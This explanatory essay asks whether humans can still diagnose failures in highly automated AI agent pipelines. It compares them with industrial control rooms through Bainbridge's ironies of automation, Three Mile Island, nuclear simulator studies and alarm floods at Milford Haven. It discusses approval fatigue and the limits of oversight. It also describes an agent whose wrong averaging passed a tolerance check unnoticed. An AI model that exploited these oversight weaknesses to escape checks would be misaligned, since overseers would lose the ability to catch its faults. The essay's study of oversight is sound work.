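# Can human overseers still diagnose failures in highly automated AI pipelines?

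## Supervising an automated process: the control room and the AI pipeline

In supervisory control, a machine runs a process while a person monitors it and steps in when something goes wrong. Chemical plants, power grids and airliners have worked this way for decades. In 2025 and 2026, a good deal of software and office work began to run this way too, with AI agents in place of the automatic controls. An AI agent is a program built around a large language model, a system that produces text in response to text. The agent takes a goal in plain language, makes a plan, and carries it out with tools such as a web browser or a file editor.

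In both a control room and an AI pipeline, someone has to catch and repair the machine's failures. This overseer may be a plant operator, an on-call engineer or a code reviewer, and usually has to find the cause of a failure as well as notice it. By the early 1980s, industrial psychologists were asking whether people can still find the cause once the machine does nearly all of the work.

### The control room

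Sensors throughout a chemical plant measure temperatures, pressures, flows and levels. Many of these measurements feed automatic controllers. Each controller continually compares a measured value, such as the level of liquid in a tank, with a target that engineers have set, and opens or closes a valve to reduce the difference. Screens in a central room show the readings, and an alarm goes off when a reading leaves its permitted range. A few operators sit in front of the screens, and on a quiet shift they have little manual work to do.

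How much of the work is automatic depends on what the plant is doing. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which most later discussion of the subject builds on, gives an example in which normal running and shutdown may be automatic, while people handle start-up and abnormal conditions. Operators then do their hands-on work when the plant is least predictable.

Automatic control can also hide the beginning of a fault. Suppose the tank springs a small leak. The level starts to drop, the controller opens the inlet valve a little further, and the level returns to its target. The reading looks normal until the valve is fully open and can no longer make up the loss. The level then falls and the alarm sounds, but by this time the leak may be large. Bainbridge called this camouflage, and said the automatic system should also monitor unusual movements of the variables. A serious fault may cause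 the opposite problem, an alarm flood, in which alarms arrive faster than anyone can read and act on them.

### The AI pipeline

An agentic pipeline is a chain of AI agents and software tools that carries out a task in many steps with little human input. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has described one that builds complete web applications in sessions of several hours. OE Global's *Anthropic details multi-agent harness for long-running applications* summarises how its three agents divide the work. A planner turns a short request into a detailed specification, a generator writes the application in stages, and an evaluator tries out the running program with a browser-testing tool and sends criticism back for another round. The evaluator is a separate agent because agents that graded their own output consistently overrated mediocre work.

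Other pipelines have more agents. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a test of Magentic-One, in which one agent plans and directs four specialists that respectively write code, run it, handle files and browse the web. Researchers asked it which two US cities where presidents were born lie farthest apart from west to east. The five agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log came to 7,230 words, about the length of a research paper. Such a log is part of the trace, the recorded sequence of an agent's messages, written reasoning, tool calls and results. An overseer has to use the trace to find out what the pipeline did.

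Agents can now work for hours without help, as Anthropic's application builder does. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November report from the evaluation organisation METR, conclude that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are rising fast and becoming harder to measure. METR measures such abilities by time horizon, which Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, defines as the time a human needs for software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability, not how long the agent itself runs.

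The people who oversee an AI pipeline differ in how closely they follow its work. The user who set the task is the most closely involved, because many agents ask for permission before a consequential step such as deleting a file. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that this user must pursue a goal with the agent and police it at the same time. The paper also describes approval fatigue, in which people who face repeated permission requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. A reviewer comes in later and decides whether to accept the finished code or analysis. The on-call engineer may know nothing about a run until an alert arrives. In a small team, one person may fill all three roles.

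Reviewers still have plenty of failures to find. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the ordinary work of Epoch AI, a research organisation. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that rank highest on Epoch's own capabilities index.

Engineers decided in advance what the tank's controller would do, and an operator can look it up. An agent instead works out its own procedure during the run and may change it when a tool returns an error. Passi and Singh argue that people delegate discretion as well as action to an agent. The overseer of an agent must therefore establish which procedure it followed before judging whether that procedure was any good.

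### Detection, diagnosis and recovery

Dealing with a failure involves detection (noticing that something is wrong), diagnosis (finding the cause), and recovery (returning the system to a good state). An error that Passi and Singh came across during fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory shows how far apart these steps can be.

The laboratory films fruit flies as they walk. Tracking software records the position of each leg tip in every frame, and an agent has to label each moment as "stance" (the leg is on the ground) or "swing" (the leg is in the air). The agent converts positions into speeds, smooths the speed curve, and labels anything above a threshold as swing. A second file lists the frames in which the fly is walking, since the labels mean nothing for a fly that is grooming itself. The lead researcher, referred to as Ryo, described an error that can occur when data pass between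 Python, which numbers items from zero, and MATLAB, which numbers them from one. If the agent overlooks this difference, every label can land one frame away from the movement it describes, even though the code runs without an error message and the plot looks plausible.

Suppose a researcher steps through the video frame by frame and sees that the swing labels begin one frame after the leg has left the ground. She has detected the error but doesn't know what caused it.

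Several causes would fit. The threshold may be too high, so that the leg has to pick up speed before it counts as moving. The smoothing may delay the curve, or the frame numbers may be off. She can narrow these down by checking where the swings end. Too high a threshold makes a swing start late and end early, while a smoothing delay or a numbering error makes it start and end late. If both ends are late, she can repeat the run without smoothing, and if the delay remains, the numbering is probably wrong. She then goes through the trace to find the step at which the agent moved the data from one language to the other. This diagnosis requires knowledge that is not in the trace, such as how a threshold affects the two ends of an interval.

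Recovery means correcting the conversion, regenerating the labels, and withdrawing any results that colleagues have built on the old ones. Its success depends on the diagnosis. If she had blamed the threshold and lowered it, the labeled start of each swing would have moved to about the right place, but the labeled end would have moved further off, and the numbering fault would have stayed in the code for the next data set.

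A fault can go undetected when the output looks correct. In another of the laboratory's tasks, the agent was supposed to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies, but it used one fly's data for the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the mean, so the answer fell within the permitted tolerance and passed. The team found the fault only when it reviewed how the agent had reached the number.

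Operators can often shut a plant down first and look for the cause afterwards, and Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap. A flight crew, however, has to keep the aircraft stable while working out what has happened. A pipeline is usually more like the plant, since someone can stop the agents and restore a backup, provided the agents have not already sent the money or published the data.

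### What automation leaves to people

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, first presented her paper at a conference in Baden-Baden in September 1982 and later published it in the engineering journal *Automatica*. It begins with designers who regard human operators as unreliable and inefficient and try to get rid of them. Bainbridge points out that the designers' own errors can be a major source of operating problems, and that they still leave the operator "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate." Nobody chose these tasks because people are good at them, and often nobody has given much thought to supporting the person who does them.

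The operator is left to monitor the automatic system and, when it goes wrong, either call someone more experienced or take over. Taking over means stabilising the process by hand and diagnosing the fault as a basis for shutdown or recovery, and these two tasks need different skills.

Research on vigilance has shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens on the display. Plants therefore need automatic alarms, and someone has to notice when the alarms stop working. Written logs do not help much, because operators can write down numbers without taking them in. A more serious problem, according to Bainbridge, is that no person can check the computer's decisions as it makes them, because it is there to decide faster than a person and take more into account. The operator can judge only whether the decisions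 look acceptable, and if the plant installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear how reliable the operator's judgement is.

Manual control skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may be no better than a beginner. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few well-timed actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes it oscillate around the target. Operators also take over when the process is already misbehaving and needs better handling than usual. Diagnosis depends on what the operator knows about the plant and its present state, and in her view people gain and keep both kinds of knowledge mainly by running the plant themselves. The paradox, as she put it, is that automation gives the operator, who no longer runs the plant, a task "only possible for someone who is in on-line control."

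The paper argues from other people's studies and the occasional anecdote, and reports no experiment of its own. One anecdote describes an automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. The paper also makes two qualifications that later writers tend to omit. The first is that operators who deal with frequent alarms all day get plenty of practice in thinking about the process, so the danger is greatest in systems that rarely fail. The second, from her conclusion, is that people who are not under time pressure can be impressive problem solvers.

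### The argument in four claims

Mitchell and colleagues carry this reasoning over to AI agents and compress it into a slogan, "oversight degrades the overseer." Spelled out for diagnosis, the argument has four claims:

1. People must diagnose some failures.
2. To diagnose, they need a current picture of the system and practised knowledge of how it works.
3. Supervising a highly automated system erodes both.
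4. Agentic pipelines share the features that cause this erosion.

If all four are true, overseers will lose the ability their organisations rely on them for. A critic needs to refute only one to defeat the argument, and each can be challenged on different grounds.

Testimony from people who build debugging tools supports the first claim. *InconLens* (2026), which presents a visual tool for examining agent systems, surveys programs that diagnose agents automatically and concludes that developers remain indispensable because these programs' performance is limited. *DiLLS* (2026) describes conventional debugging as scanning logs and execution histories. Both papers date from early 2026, though, and claims about what machines cannot yet do go out of date quickly. Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that better-aligned AI will make human oversight obsolete by arguing that it assumes advances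 nobody has demonstrated, and that safety frameworks and regulations require oversight today. Those requirements lend little support to the first claim, because a rule that someone must oversee a system does not show that its faults need a human to diagnose them.

The second claim comes from settings where the process keeps running while people diagnose it. A reviewer with a complete trace and plenty of time might reconstruct the run from scratch, and the remark about people without time pressure suggests that some would do it well. This supports the objection that overseers simply need better tools, such as clearer explanations and fuller logs. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but answer that explanations can be wrong and that users seldom engage with every detail. The second point is easy to believe, given the 7,230 words behind one geography question.

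One objection to the third claim is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. The reply is that a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while keeping track of a plan with many steps. This distinction is fair and explains why overseeing an agent is harder, but it doesn't explain why doing so should make people worse at it. For evidence of that decline, Mitchell and colleagues rely a good deal on self-reports and on studies of other uses of AI, such as essay writing. There is a much longer record of evidence from control rooms and simulators.

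The fourth claim has the least support so far. Overseeing an AI pipeline does resemble control-room work, in that the overseer mostly watches or approves, and material arrives faster than anyone can review it. Passi and Singh add that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people grow complacent. (Passi is an author of both papers, so their agreement counts for less than it would if the papers were independent.) But agents that fall short of an employee's standard give their reviewers steady work, much as frequent alarms did for the operators Bainbridge worried about least. How much reviewers learn from that work is uncertain, since correcting an agent's analysis differs from doing the analysis, and there will be less of it to do as the agents improve.

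## What diagnosing a fault requires

The researcher with the mislabelled fruit flies looked for the fault first by testing possible causes against the labels, then by going through the trace. Jens Rasmussen, an engineer at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, distinguished these two ways of searching in the 1970s and early 1980s, after studying electronics technicians doing repairs and operators in process plants. Each requires a different kind of knowledge, so the claim that people need a current picture of the system and practised knowledge of how it works is truer of some searches than of others.

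### Searching the system and matching the symptoms

In what Rasmussen called topographic search, a person compares a faulty system with its normal state, one part at a time, and locates the fault where the two differ. In the earlier example of the leaking tank, the level is still falling with the inlet valve fully open. An operator finds that the supply pump is running normally, that the inlet is passing as much water as a fully open valve should, and that the outlet is passing no more than usual. More water is entering the tank than is leaving through the outlet, so the loss must be at the tank itself. The operator can work this out without having seen a leak before, or even having thought of one.

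The operator needs a map of the plant, a normal reading for every point on it, and time to take the readings one after another. For *Mental Procedures in Real-Life Tasks* (1974), Rasmussen and his colleague Jensen recorded technicians thinking aloud as they repaired instruments. The technicians preferred to move quickly along the signal path, judging each reading good or bad, and seldom stopped to work out how the instrument functioned. Rasmussen and Jensen thought this sensible, though it looks wasteful to an engineer because it ignores most of the information in each reading. A measurement takes seconds, while a long chain of reasoning is slow and easy to lose track of.

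Topographic search fails when there is no dependable normal state to compare with. During start-up, or once a disturbance has spread, nearly every reading is abnormal, so the comparison can't isolate the fault. Automatic control can also make readings abnormal where nothing is faulty, as when the flow into the leaking tank is far above normal although the inlet is sound. Unlike an agent's trace, a plant also keeps changing while the operator works through it.

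Symptomatic search starts from the pattern of symptoms as a whole. The quickest form is recognition, as when a mechanic knows a worn bearing by its sound. Someone without that experience can use a printed table of symptoms and causes instead. Recognition takes seconds and a few readings, but it covers only faults that somebody has already met or foreseen, and it goes wrong when a new fault resembles an old one. Experts can make this mistake too. In *Troubleshooting in Mechanics*, Besnard and Cacitti (2001) cite an earlier study of theirs in which surface cues led electronics experts to use rules of thumb, even when the rules had no bearing on the fault.

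The slower form of symptomatic search is to suppose a fault, work out what it would cause, and look for that. For example, if the tank's supply pump has failed, the flow through the inlet will be low, whereas if the tank is leaking, the flow will be high and water will be collecting underneath. One well-chosen reading may identify the fault, and the method can find faults nobody has seen before. But the person must be able to mentally simulate the system with the fault, and to keep several such simulations distinct while the real system keeps changing. The method also fails if the person never thinks of the true cause. According to *A Technicians Perspective*, an essay on troubleshooting, experts typically consider no more than about seven hypotheses, and there is a good chance they will never find a cause that isn't among them.

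### Skills, rules and knowledge

Rasmussen also sorted behaviour by how much thinking it takes, most fully in *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983). Skill-based behaviour takes almost no conscious attention, like steering along a familiar road or easing a valve open by feel. In rule-based behaviour, a person recognises a situation and applies a stored rule, such as reducing the inflow when the level is high. The rule may come from training, a colleague or a manual. Knowledge-based behaviour begins when no rule fits. The person then has to decide which goal matters most, reason from a mental model of how the system works, and test a plan mentally before trying it on the plant.

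No rule exists for a fault that nobody has foreseen, so operators have to use knowledge-based reasoning, working from what they know about the plant. They are slower and make more mistakes when they reason this way, and they often start only after the usual rules have failed and the plant has got worse. Some never start, because a new fault can produce a familiar cue, and an operator may then apply the well-learned rule attached to that cue without realizing that the fault is new.

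To reason from a model of the process, an operator also needs to know what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge argued that working operators keep in mind conclusions about what the process is about to do and how that will affect their next decision, more than a list of readings. This understanding takes time to build, and operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process. An operator who must act immediately after a long period of monitoring has much less of this understanding to act on.

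### Three Mile Island

In the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, a trained crew applied a good rule to the wrong situation. In a reactor of this type, pumps push water through the core at a pressure high enough to stop it boiling. The water gives up its heat in the steam generators and returns to the core. A tank called the pressuriser, which normally has a cushion of steam above its water, keeps the pressure steady. A relief valve on top of the tank opens when the pressure gets too high, and if it sticks open, operators can close off the line with a second valve, called the block valve. The crew had no gauge for the water level in the reactor itself, so they judged how much water the system held from the level in the pressuriser.

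The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island reported in October 1979 that the accident began just after 4:00 a.m. on 28 March, when the pumps feeding the steam generators stopped. Pressure rose, the relief valve opened, and within eight seconds the reactor had shut itself down, all of which was normal. The valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open. The light on the control panel showed only that the signal to close had been sent, and the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Coolant escaped through the valve for the next 2 hours and 22 minutes.

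Two minutes in, with the pressure still falling, emergency pumps started automatically and injected about 1,000 gallons (3,800 litres) of water a minute, which the reactor needed. But the water level in the pressuriser was rising, and the operators had learned never to let the system "go solid", or fill completely with water, leaving no cushion of steam. About two and a half minutes later, an operator shut down one emergency pump and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. The crew then began to drain water from the system. By five and a half minutes, water in the reactor was starting to boil, and the steam was pushing water out of the reactor and into the pressuriser. This loss of water from the core made the pressuriser level rise, which the crew took as further proof that the system had too much water.

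The rule that a high level means too much water works as long as the water stays liquid. An operator who had reasoned about the whole system might have asked how it could be overfull while its pressure was dropping. Some people did notice the contradiction. George Kunder, the plant's superintendent of technical support, reached the control room at about 4:45 and later testified that he had never seen the level go so high while the pressure was low. Nobody had a stored pattern for this combination, and the conditions made it hard to work out. More than a hundred alarms had gone off within minutes, and for the first eight minutes closed valves had also kept emergency water from the steam generators, which gave the crew another problem to deal with.

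There was plenty of evidence that the valve was open. One emergency procedure listed a temperature of 200°F (93°C) in the drain pipe behind the relief valve as a sign that the valve was open. But a valve there had been leaking slightly for some time, so the pipe was usually close to 200°F. The shift supervisor recalled readings of about 230°F and attributed them to heat left over from the valve's brief opening, but the recorded temperature reached 285°F (141°C). At 4:11 an alarm showed water collecting at the bottom of the containment building, which surrounds the reactor. Soon after 5:00 the main coolant pumps began to shake violently because they were pumping steam along with the water. The crew switched them off to protect them, which stopped the forced flow of water through the core.

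At 6:22 somebody finally closed the block valve. The Commission left open whose idea it was, although the usual account credits a newcomer who saw what the crew had missed. The reactor manufacturer's representative remembered asking during a conference call whether the valve was shut. One of the operators testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested closing it, but also that the crew closed it because they could think of nothing else to try. The closure did not amount to a full diagnosis, because nearly another hour passed before the crew turned the emergency pumps back up. By 6:48 as much as two-thirds of the core may have stood above the water.

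The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island did not accept operator error as the fundamental cause, though other investigators blamed it. The Commission agreed that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. But an indicator light had misled them, and the written procedure for a stuck relief valve left out the fact that coolant would keep escaping until someone closed the block valve. Their training had also taught them to fear too much water and had covered little about how a leak of this size would look.

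### Fixation

In *Fixation Errors* (1990), Véronique De Keyser and David Woods described three ways people fail to revise an assessment as evidence against it builds up. A wrong first guess is ordinary, and it becomes a fixation only when someone keeps it despite evidence that should have changed their mind. Some people hold to one explanation and fit every new sign into it ("this and nothing else"). Others move from one explanation to the next without ever considering the right one ("everything but that"). Still others remain convinced that nothing is seriously wrong ("everything is OK").

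The crew at Three Mile Island mostly showed the first pattern. They had a separate and fairly reasonable explanation for the hot drain pipe, and the rising level seemed to confirm their view. An open valve would have explained nearly all the signs if anyone had considered them together and looked for a single cause. Fixation is hard to escape because people see new readings one at a time, and it's easier to explain away one reading than to give up an explanation that already fits ten others.

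A newcomer has no such account to defend and may question what everyone else considers settled. But arriving late is not enough, because Kunder came in at 4:45 and saw that the readings were strange, and the valve still stayed open for another 97 minutes. If the manufacturer's representative did prompt the closure, it helped to ask about a specific valve, since someone could answer by walking to the back of the control room.

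### Can written procedures replace understanding?

By Bainbridge's argument, an overseer with better instructions than the crew had would still need to understand the plant. Procedures cannot cover every possibility, she wrote, so organisations expect operators to fill in the gaps. She found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence.

By the 1990s, crews at American nuclear plants had to follow detailed emergency procedures step by step. *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies* (Roth, Mumaw and Lewis, 1994), a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, examined what the crews still had to work out for themselves. At each of two plants, up to 11 crews of four or five people went through two emergencies in a full training simulator during their regular retraining, which gave 38 usable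 cases. Some crews were working shifts, and others were administrative staff who kept up their licences. The researchers filmed the crews and looked for actions that no procedure step required, such as checking a gauge to test a hunch.

In one pair of scenarios, coolant leaked from the reactor into a neighbouring low-pressure system. A relief valve there discharged into a tank inside the containment building, and the tank burst. The first symptoms therefore looked like an ordinary leak inside containment, and the procedures led the crews to treat it as one. At the first plant, the crews eventually reached a step that required them to identify and isolate the leak but gave no advice on how. The second plant had a suitable procedure, but eight of the nine crews could not reach it by following the steps, because the radiation that should have sent them there appeared too late or the check for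 it was on a branch they had not taken.

Most crews diagnosed the fault anyway. At the first plant, eight of the 11 found a single explanation for all the symptoms, two decided that they had two unrelated leaks, and one traced the problem to the right system but no further. Knowing the plant's current state helped a good deal. Five crews noticed an early alarm from the low-pressure system, and four of them located the problem early. Of the six crews that missed it among the other alarms, four recognised the problem only after someone outside the control room phoned and pointed them towards it.

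At the second plant, five of the nine crews realised that this was no ordinary leak because pressure and humidity in the containment building rose less than they expected, given how fast the reactor was losing water. Control rooms have alarms for high humidity but not for humidity that should have risen and hasn't. To notice that, someone must already know what the suspected fault would do.

The other pair of scenarios closely resembled the Three Mile Island accident. The crews had lost the water supply to their steam generators and were following procedures that focused on that loss. In one step, they opened the relief valve on the pressuriser and closed it again. The valve then read closed but leaked. Ten of the fifteen crews that faced this leak identified it. Several recognised it from the combination that had baffled Kunder fifteen years earlier, a rising level with falling pressure.

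One supervisor reasoned aloud that the leak had to be in the steam at the top of the pressuriser, and his crew closed the block valve to see what would happen. The pressure in the tank downstream stopped rising, which confirmed the guess. Another crew saw the same symptoms and watched the water level in the reactor drop, but never connected the two. Their supervisor acknowledged that they could not account for something and went back to restoring the water supply. A third crew showed the pattern De Keyser and Woods called "this and nothing else" by blaming everything on a drain line that was out of service, although this could not explain the steam forming in the reactor.

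Roth and colleagues estimate that roughly a tenth of crews had difficulty. That estimate is generous to the crews, since a third of those facing the leaking valve did not find it. In one of these five failures, only the supervisor did not know the scenario; the other three crew members did, and gave him readings without interpreting them. The study also gives some support to the idea that it takes a second person to break a fixation. At the first plant, three crews replaced an implausible explanation of the leak with a better one, and each time someone other than the person who proposed the first explanation suggested the better one. But in a crew of five, four people did not propose the first explanation, so chance alone would produce this result all three times in about half of cases.

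Following the procedures exactly would sometimes have done harm. After restoring the water supply by an unusual route, crews at the second plant returned to a procedure with a step that would have shut the valve they were now relying on. All eight crews that got this far left the valve open. Another crew's pumps were only just keeping up with the leak, so the pressure rose slightly when they ran and fell when they stopped, and each change required a switch between two procedures. The crew might have kept switching indefinitely if its technical adviser had not noticed the loop and found a way out of it.

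Crews also misjudged when to depart from procedures. Seven crews reached a step that called for emergency injection because the pressure was low, and all seven decided to skip it because they believed their own cooling of the plant had lowered the pressure. Five were right, but the other two had a leaking relief valve, and the skipped step would have helped them. A crew that departs from a procedure because of a wrong diagnosis may do worse than one that follows it. At other times, crews followed procedures too strictly. A note in one procedure allowed them to start injection themselves if conditions degraded, but in the debriefing six of eight crews said that they had to wait for an explicit numerical limit.

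Diagnosis also took time away from following the procedures. In the coolant-leak scenarios, some crews split up, so that one group looked for the leak while the other continued with the steps. These crews began the final cooldown after 33 minutes on average, compared with 52 minutes for crews that alternated between the two jobs. The comparison included only 16 crews, and they chose how to work, so the crews that split up may have been better to begin with.

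The researchers designed these scenarios to expose gaps in the procedures, so the results cannot show how often real emergencies do the same. The study also did not compare practised crews with unpractised ones, since everyone held a licence and was in the middle of retraining. It is good evidence that diagnosis draws on knowing the plant's current state and understanding how the plant works, but it is not evidence that operators lose that understanding without practice.

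Roth and colleagues concede the strongest point in favour of procedures, which is that nuclear plants' emergency procedures can protect the core without identifying the fault. Crews that followed them by rote in these scenarios would eventually have prevented severe damage, but it would have taken longer and left the plant in a worse state. In one scenario, the indicated water level in the reactor would have dropped below 40% before any step required injection. Procedures can therefore substitute for much of the understanding otherwise needed where a system has a few vital functions, such as cooling, that people can protect without knowing the cause. Stopping an agentic pipeline and restoring a backup is a similar measure. It would have kept further bad labels from reaching the fly researcher's colleagues, but it would not have helped her learn whether the threshold, the smoothing or the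 frame numbers were at fault.

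## Alarm floods

Operators need to know what a plant is doing now as well as how it works. Alarms are supposed to help with that, but during a large disturbance they can arrive too fast for anyone to read. Most simulator crews that missed an early alarm among many others needed a phone call from outside to find a coolant leak.

Three documents set the usual targets for alarm systems: EEMUA 191, a guide from a British association of industrial equipment users; ISA-18.2, an American standard; and IEC 62682, an international one. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) brings their figures together. An alarm flood begins when alarms arrive faster than the operator can manage, for example more than ten in ten minutes, and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. Because the threshold for ending a flood is lower, a rate that hovers around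 ten counts as one flood rather than several short ones.

When a plant is running steadily, the target is about one alarm every ten minutes at each operator's console, and more than two in that time is poor. This is because an operator needs about ten minutes, on average, to assess an alarm, act on it and see the reading start to recover. The same reasoning would apply to an AI agent's approval requests, if the person is meant to actually assess each one. A plant should spend less than 1% of its time in alarm floods, which still allows about seven hours a month.

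The guidance also ranks alarms by priority, so that operators know which to deal with first. About 80% should be low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. Foord's *Human factors result in alarms and trips failing to achieve the expected risk reduction* gives EEMUA 191's maximum rates as ten low-priority alarms an hour, two medium ones an hour and five high ones a shift. Over an eight-hour shift, these rates match the recommended proportions almost exactly and add up to between 12 and 13 alarms an hour, or roughly one every five minutes, which is also the highest long-term rate that EEMUA considers manageable.

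People can notice alarms much faster than the flood threshold of ten in ten minutes. In *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, Stanton, Harrison and colleagues had 45 volunteers sort alarm messages as they scrolled up a screen, clicking one of four buttons for a target message and a fifth for anything else. The volunteers also compared pairs of rotated shapes in spare moments. They did worse when a message came every second than when one came every four seconds, but slowing the rate to one every eight seconds made no further difference. One message every four seconds is 150 in ten minutes, or fifteen times the threshold. But the volunteers did not have to understand a plant or act on the alarms they sorted. The threshold makes sense as a limit on how many alarms a person can deal with. A crew may detect every alarm in a flood and still not diagnose the fault.

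### How one fault fills the list

Pipes connect the parts of a plant, so a fault in one place changes flows, levels, pressures and temperatures in many others. Engineers usually give each measurement its own alarm limit, so one fault can set off many alarms. They also tend to choose limits that suit normal operation. When a unit shuts down, its flow should drop to zero and its pressure should fall, but both changes set off alarms.

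Bransby and Jenkinson (1997), in *Alarm management in the chemical and power industries*, described a survey they were carrying out for the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. Their full report opens with an invented accident, which Foord reprints. They based the operator's use of alarms in that account on events reported to them and on one observed plant shutdown.

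In the story, a scaffolder slips and closes the air supply to a valve on a reactor's feed line. The valve shuts, the flow into the reactor falls, and the reactor trips (shuts down automatically) because its level is too low. For the next 20 minutes, more than 30 alarms a minute arrive while the operator, Reg, tries to keep the rest of the plant running. He quickly finds the closed valve on a screen that shows the whole reactor, but he learns why it closed only when a colleague goes to look and phones back. The alarms he sees report the low flow and the trip, which are consequences of the lost air supply.

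Reg silences the alarms without reading them. When he opens the list after half an hour, it fills eight pages, and more than half of the entries are high priority. Halfway down the fifth page is an alarm for a high level in a surge tank. The cause is a separate fault, a temporary change that a technician left in the software that controls the tank's vent. Reg found the first fault without the alarm list, but he misses this one because its alarm is buried among the others, and gas escapes and explodes.

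The order of the alarms can help identify a cause. According to Digital Refining's *Alarm floods and plant incidents*, the first alarm or two indicate the initiating event, and the redundant ones follow. This rule is useful but has exceptions. For example, the level in a large tank next to the fault may take longer to reach its alarm limit than a flow further away. The first alarms are also the first to scroll off the screen. Older control rooms have a panel with a fixed light for each alarm, which shows where the trouble is. But Stanton and colleagues point out that an alarm on these panels looks like all the others once the operator has accepted it, so the order is lost.

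Some entries in a flood carry no new information. A chattering alarm keeps switching on and off because a reading is hovering around its limit. In Reg's control room, one alarm returned every 15 seconds, or 40 times in ten minutes, which is enough for a flood by itself. Engineers can prevent much of this with a deadband, which keeps the alarm on until the reading has moved a set distance back from the limit. A stale alarm stays on for a day or more, often because someone has taken the equipment out of service or not yet repaired it. An agentic pipeline can similarly fill its log if a wrong file path early in a run makes every later step return an error.

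### Milford Haven

On the morning of 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disturbed the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales and the Pembroke Cracking Company plant beside it. Lightning started a fire in the unit that supplied the cracking plant with feed, and staff shut it down. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* reports that every unit at the cracking plant then shut down during the morning except the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into petrol and lighter products.

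The cracker included a debutaniser, a column that separates butane and similar light products from petrol. Liquid should have flowed from it to the next column through an outlet that HSE's investigators labelled valve B. The control system showed valve B as open, but it was shut. Pumps kept sending liquid into the debutaniser. Once the column was full, the liquid could leave only through the pressure relief system, which led to the flare, where the refinery burned off unwanted gas.

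A drum on the flare line was meant to catch liquid before it reached the flare. It filled faster than it could empty, and liquid broke through into an outlet pipe designed for gas. The pipe failed and released about 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons, which ignited about 110 metres away and exploded, some five hours after the trouble began. Firefighters cooled the neighbouring vessels and let the fires burn until Tuesday evening, because the explosion had disabled the flare and putting the fires out would have been more dangerous.

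According to HSE's full investigation report, published in 1997, the alarm system had about 2,040 configured alarms, and 87% of them were high priority. The guidance now recommends 5%. During the upset, an alarm came every two to three seconds. In the last 10.7 minutes before the explosion, two operators received 275 alarms. If they shared them equally, each received about 128 per ten minutes, which is about 13 times the rate that counts as a flood.

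About 25 minutes before the explosion, an alarm warned of a high liquid level in the flare drum, but nobody is known to have seen it. Almost every other alarm had the same priority, so its priority could hardly have made it stand out. If somebody had seen it and stopped the flow into the debutaniser, the drum might not have overflowed, even with the cause still unknown.

The operators could in principle have found the shut valve with a mass balance, which compares what enters a vessel with what leaves it. Any difference must be collecting inside. Suppose 50 tonnes of liquid an hour enter the debutaniser and 10 leave the top as vapour (these figures are invented). If valve B is open and working, about 40 tonnes an hour should flow out through it, and the level should stay roughly constant. If the level is rising and the next column is receiving nothing, the valve is not passing liquid, whatever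 position the control system shows.

This is the same comparison that located the leak in the earlier tank example. It uses flows and levels that the plant already measures, and it works even if nobody anticipated this valve failing. A mass balance can be inexact during an upset, when flows are changing and some meters are outside their normal range, but a column that fills for hours with its outlet apparently open produces an imbalance far larger than that error. A pipeline that handles records allows a similar check, because the number of rows it reads should equal the number it writes plus the number it rejects.

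No screen at Milford Haven showed these figures together. HSE found that the control panel graphics lacked the necessary overviews of the process, so an operator would have had to look up readings on different screens, remember them and do the calculation while new alarms kept sounding. Although the crew had five hours, much longer than most of the simulator crews had, an alarm every few seconds kept them under pressure all morning. Bainbridge's remark about impressive problem solvers, which was about people who are not under time pressure, did not apply to them.

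Besides the alarm flood, HSE blamed poor maintenance of the plant and its instruments, and a plant modification whose consequences nobody had assessed. It also criticised attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. A shutdown would have removed the danger without requiring anyone to diagnose the valve. But as at Three Mile Island, people believed they could carry on partly because of a misleading indication of a valve's position.

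### How common floods were

The HSE survey found similar problems elsewhere. Campbell Brown (1997) recorded its interim results in *Synopsis*, notes for BP colleagues on a conference about alarm floods. By June 1997, Bransby and Jenkinson's survey had covered 14 plants and three engineering headquarters. The plants included four refineries, five chemical plants and three power stations. Some plants averaged more than one alarm every two minutes, at least five times the present target for steady running. Common problems included floods during upsets, repeating alarms and alarms from out-of-service equipment. Operators sometimes accepted alarms "blindly".

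The survey's researchers estimated that better alarm systems might prevent incidents costing up to £1 million per site per year. Foord reports from the full document that sites very rarely had a written response for every alarm; the nuclear power station the researchers visited was the exception. According to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, the researchers concluded that the problems at Milford Haven were widespread and preventable. They had set out to study best practice, so the plants they visited may have been better than average. HSE's findings became the basis of EEMUA 191, first published in 1999.

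Atkinson (2015), in *Measuring the Human Response to Alarms*, gives the industry average as two to four alarms per ten minutes, citing the survey and EEMUA. This average doesn't show how many alarms operators face on a bad day. In September 1998, explosions at the Longford gas plant in Australia killed two people and cut off Melbourne's gas for two weeks. According to HPOG's *Alarm handling*, operators there typically received 300 to 400 alarms a day, or two to three every ten minutes, which is in line with the average. But one incident at the plant produced 8,500 alarms, and operators routinely ignored alarms.

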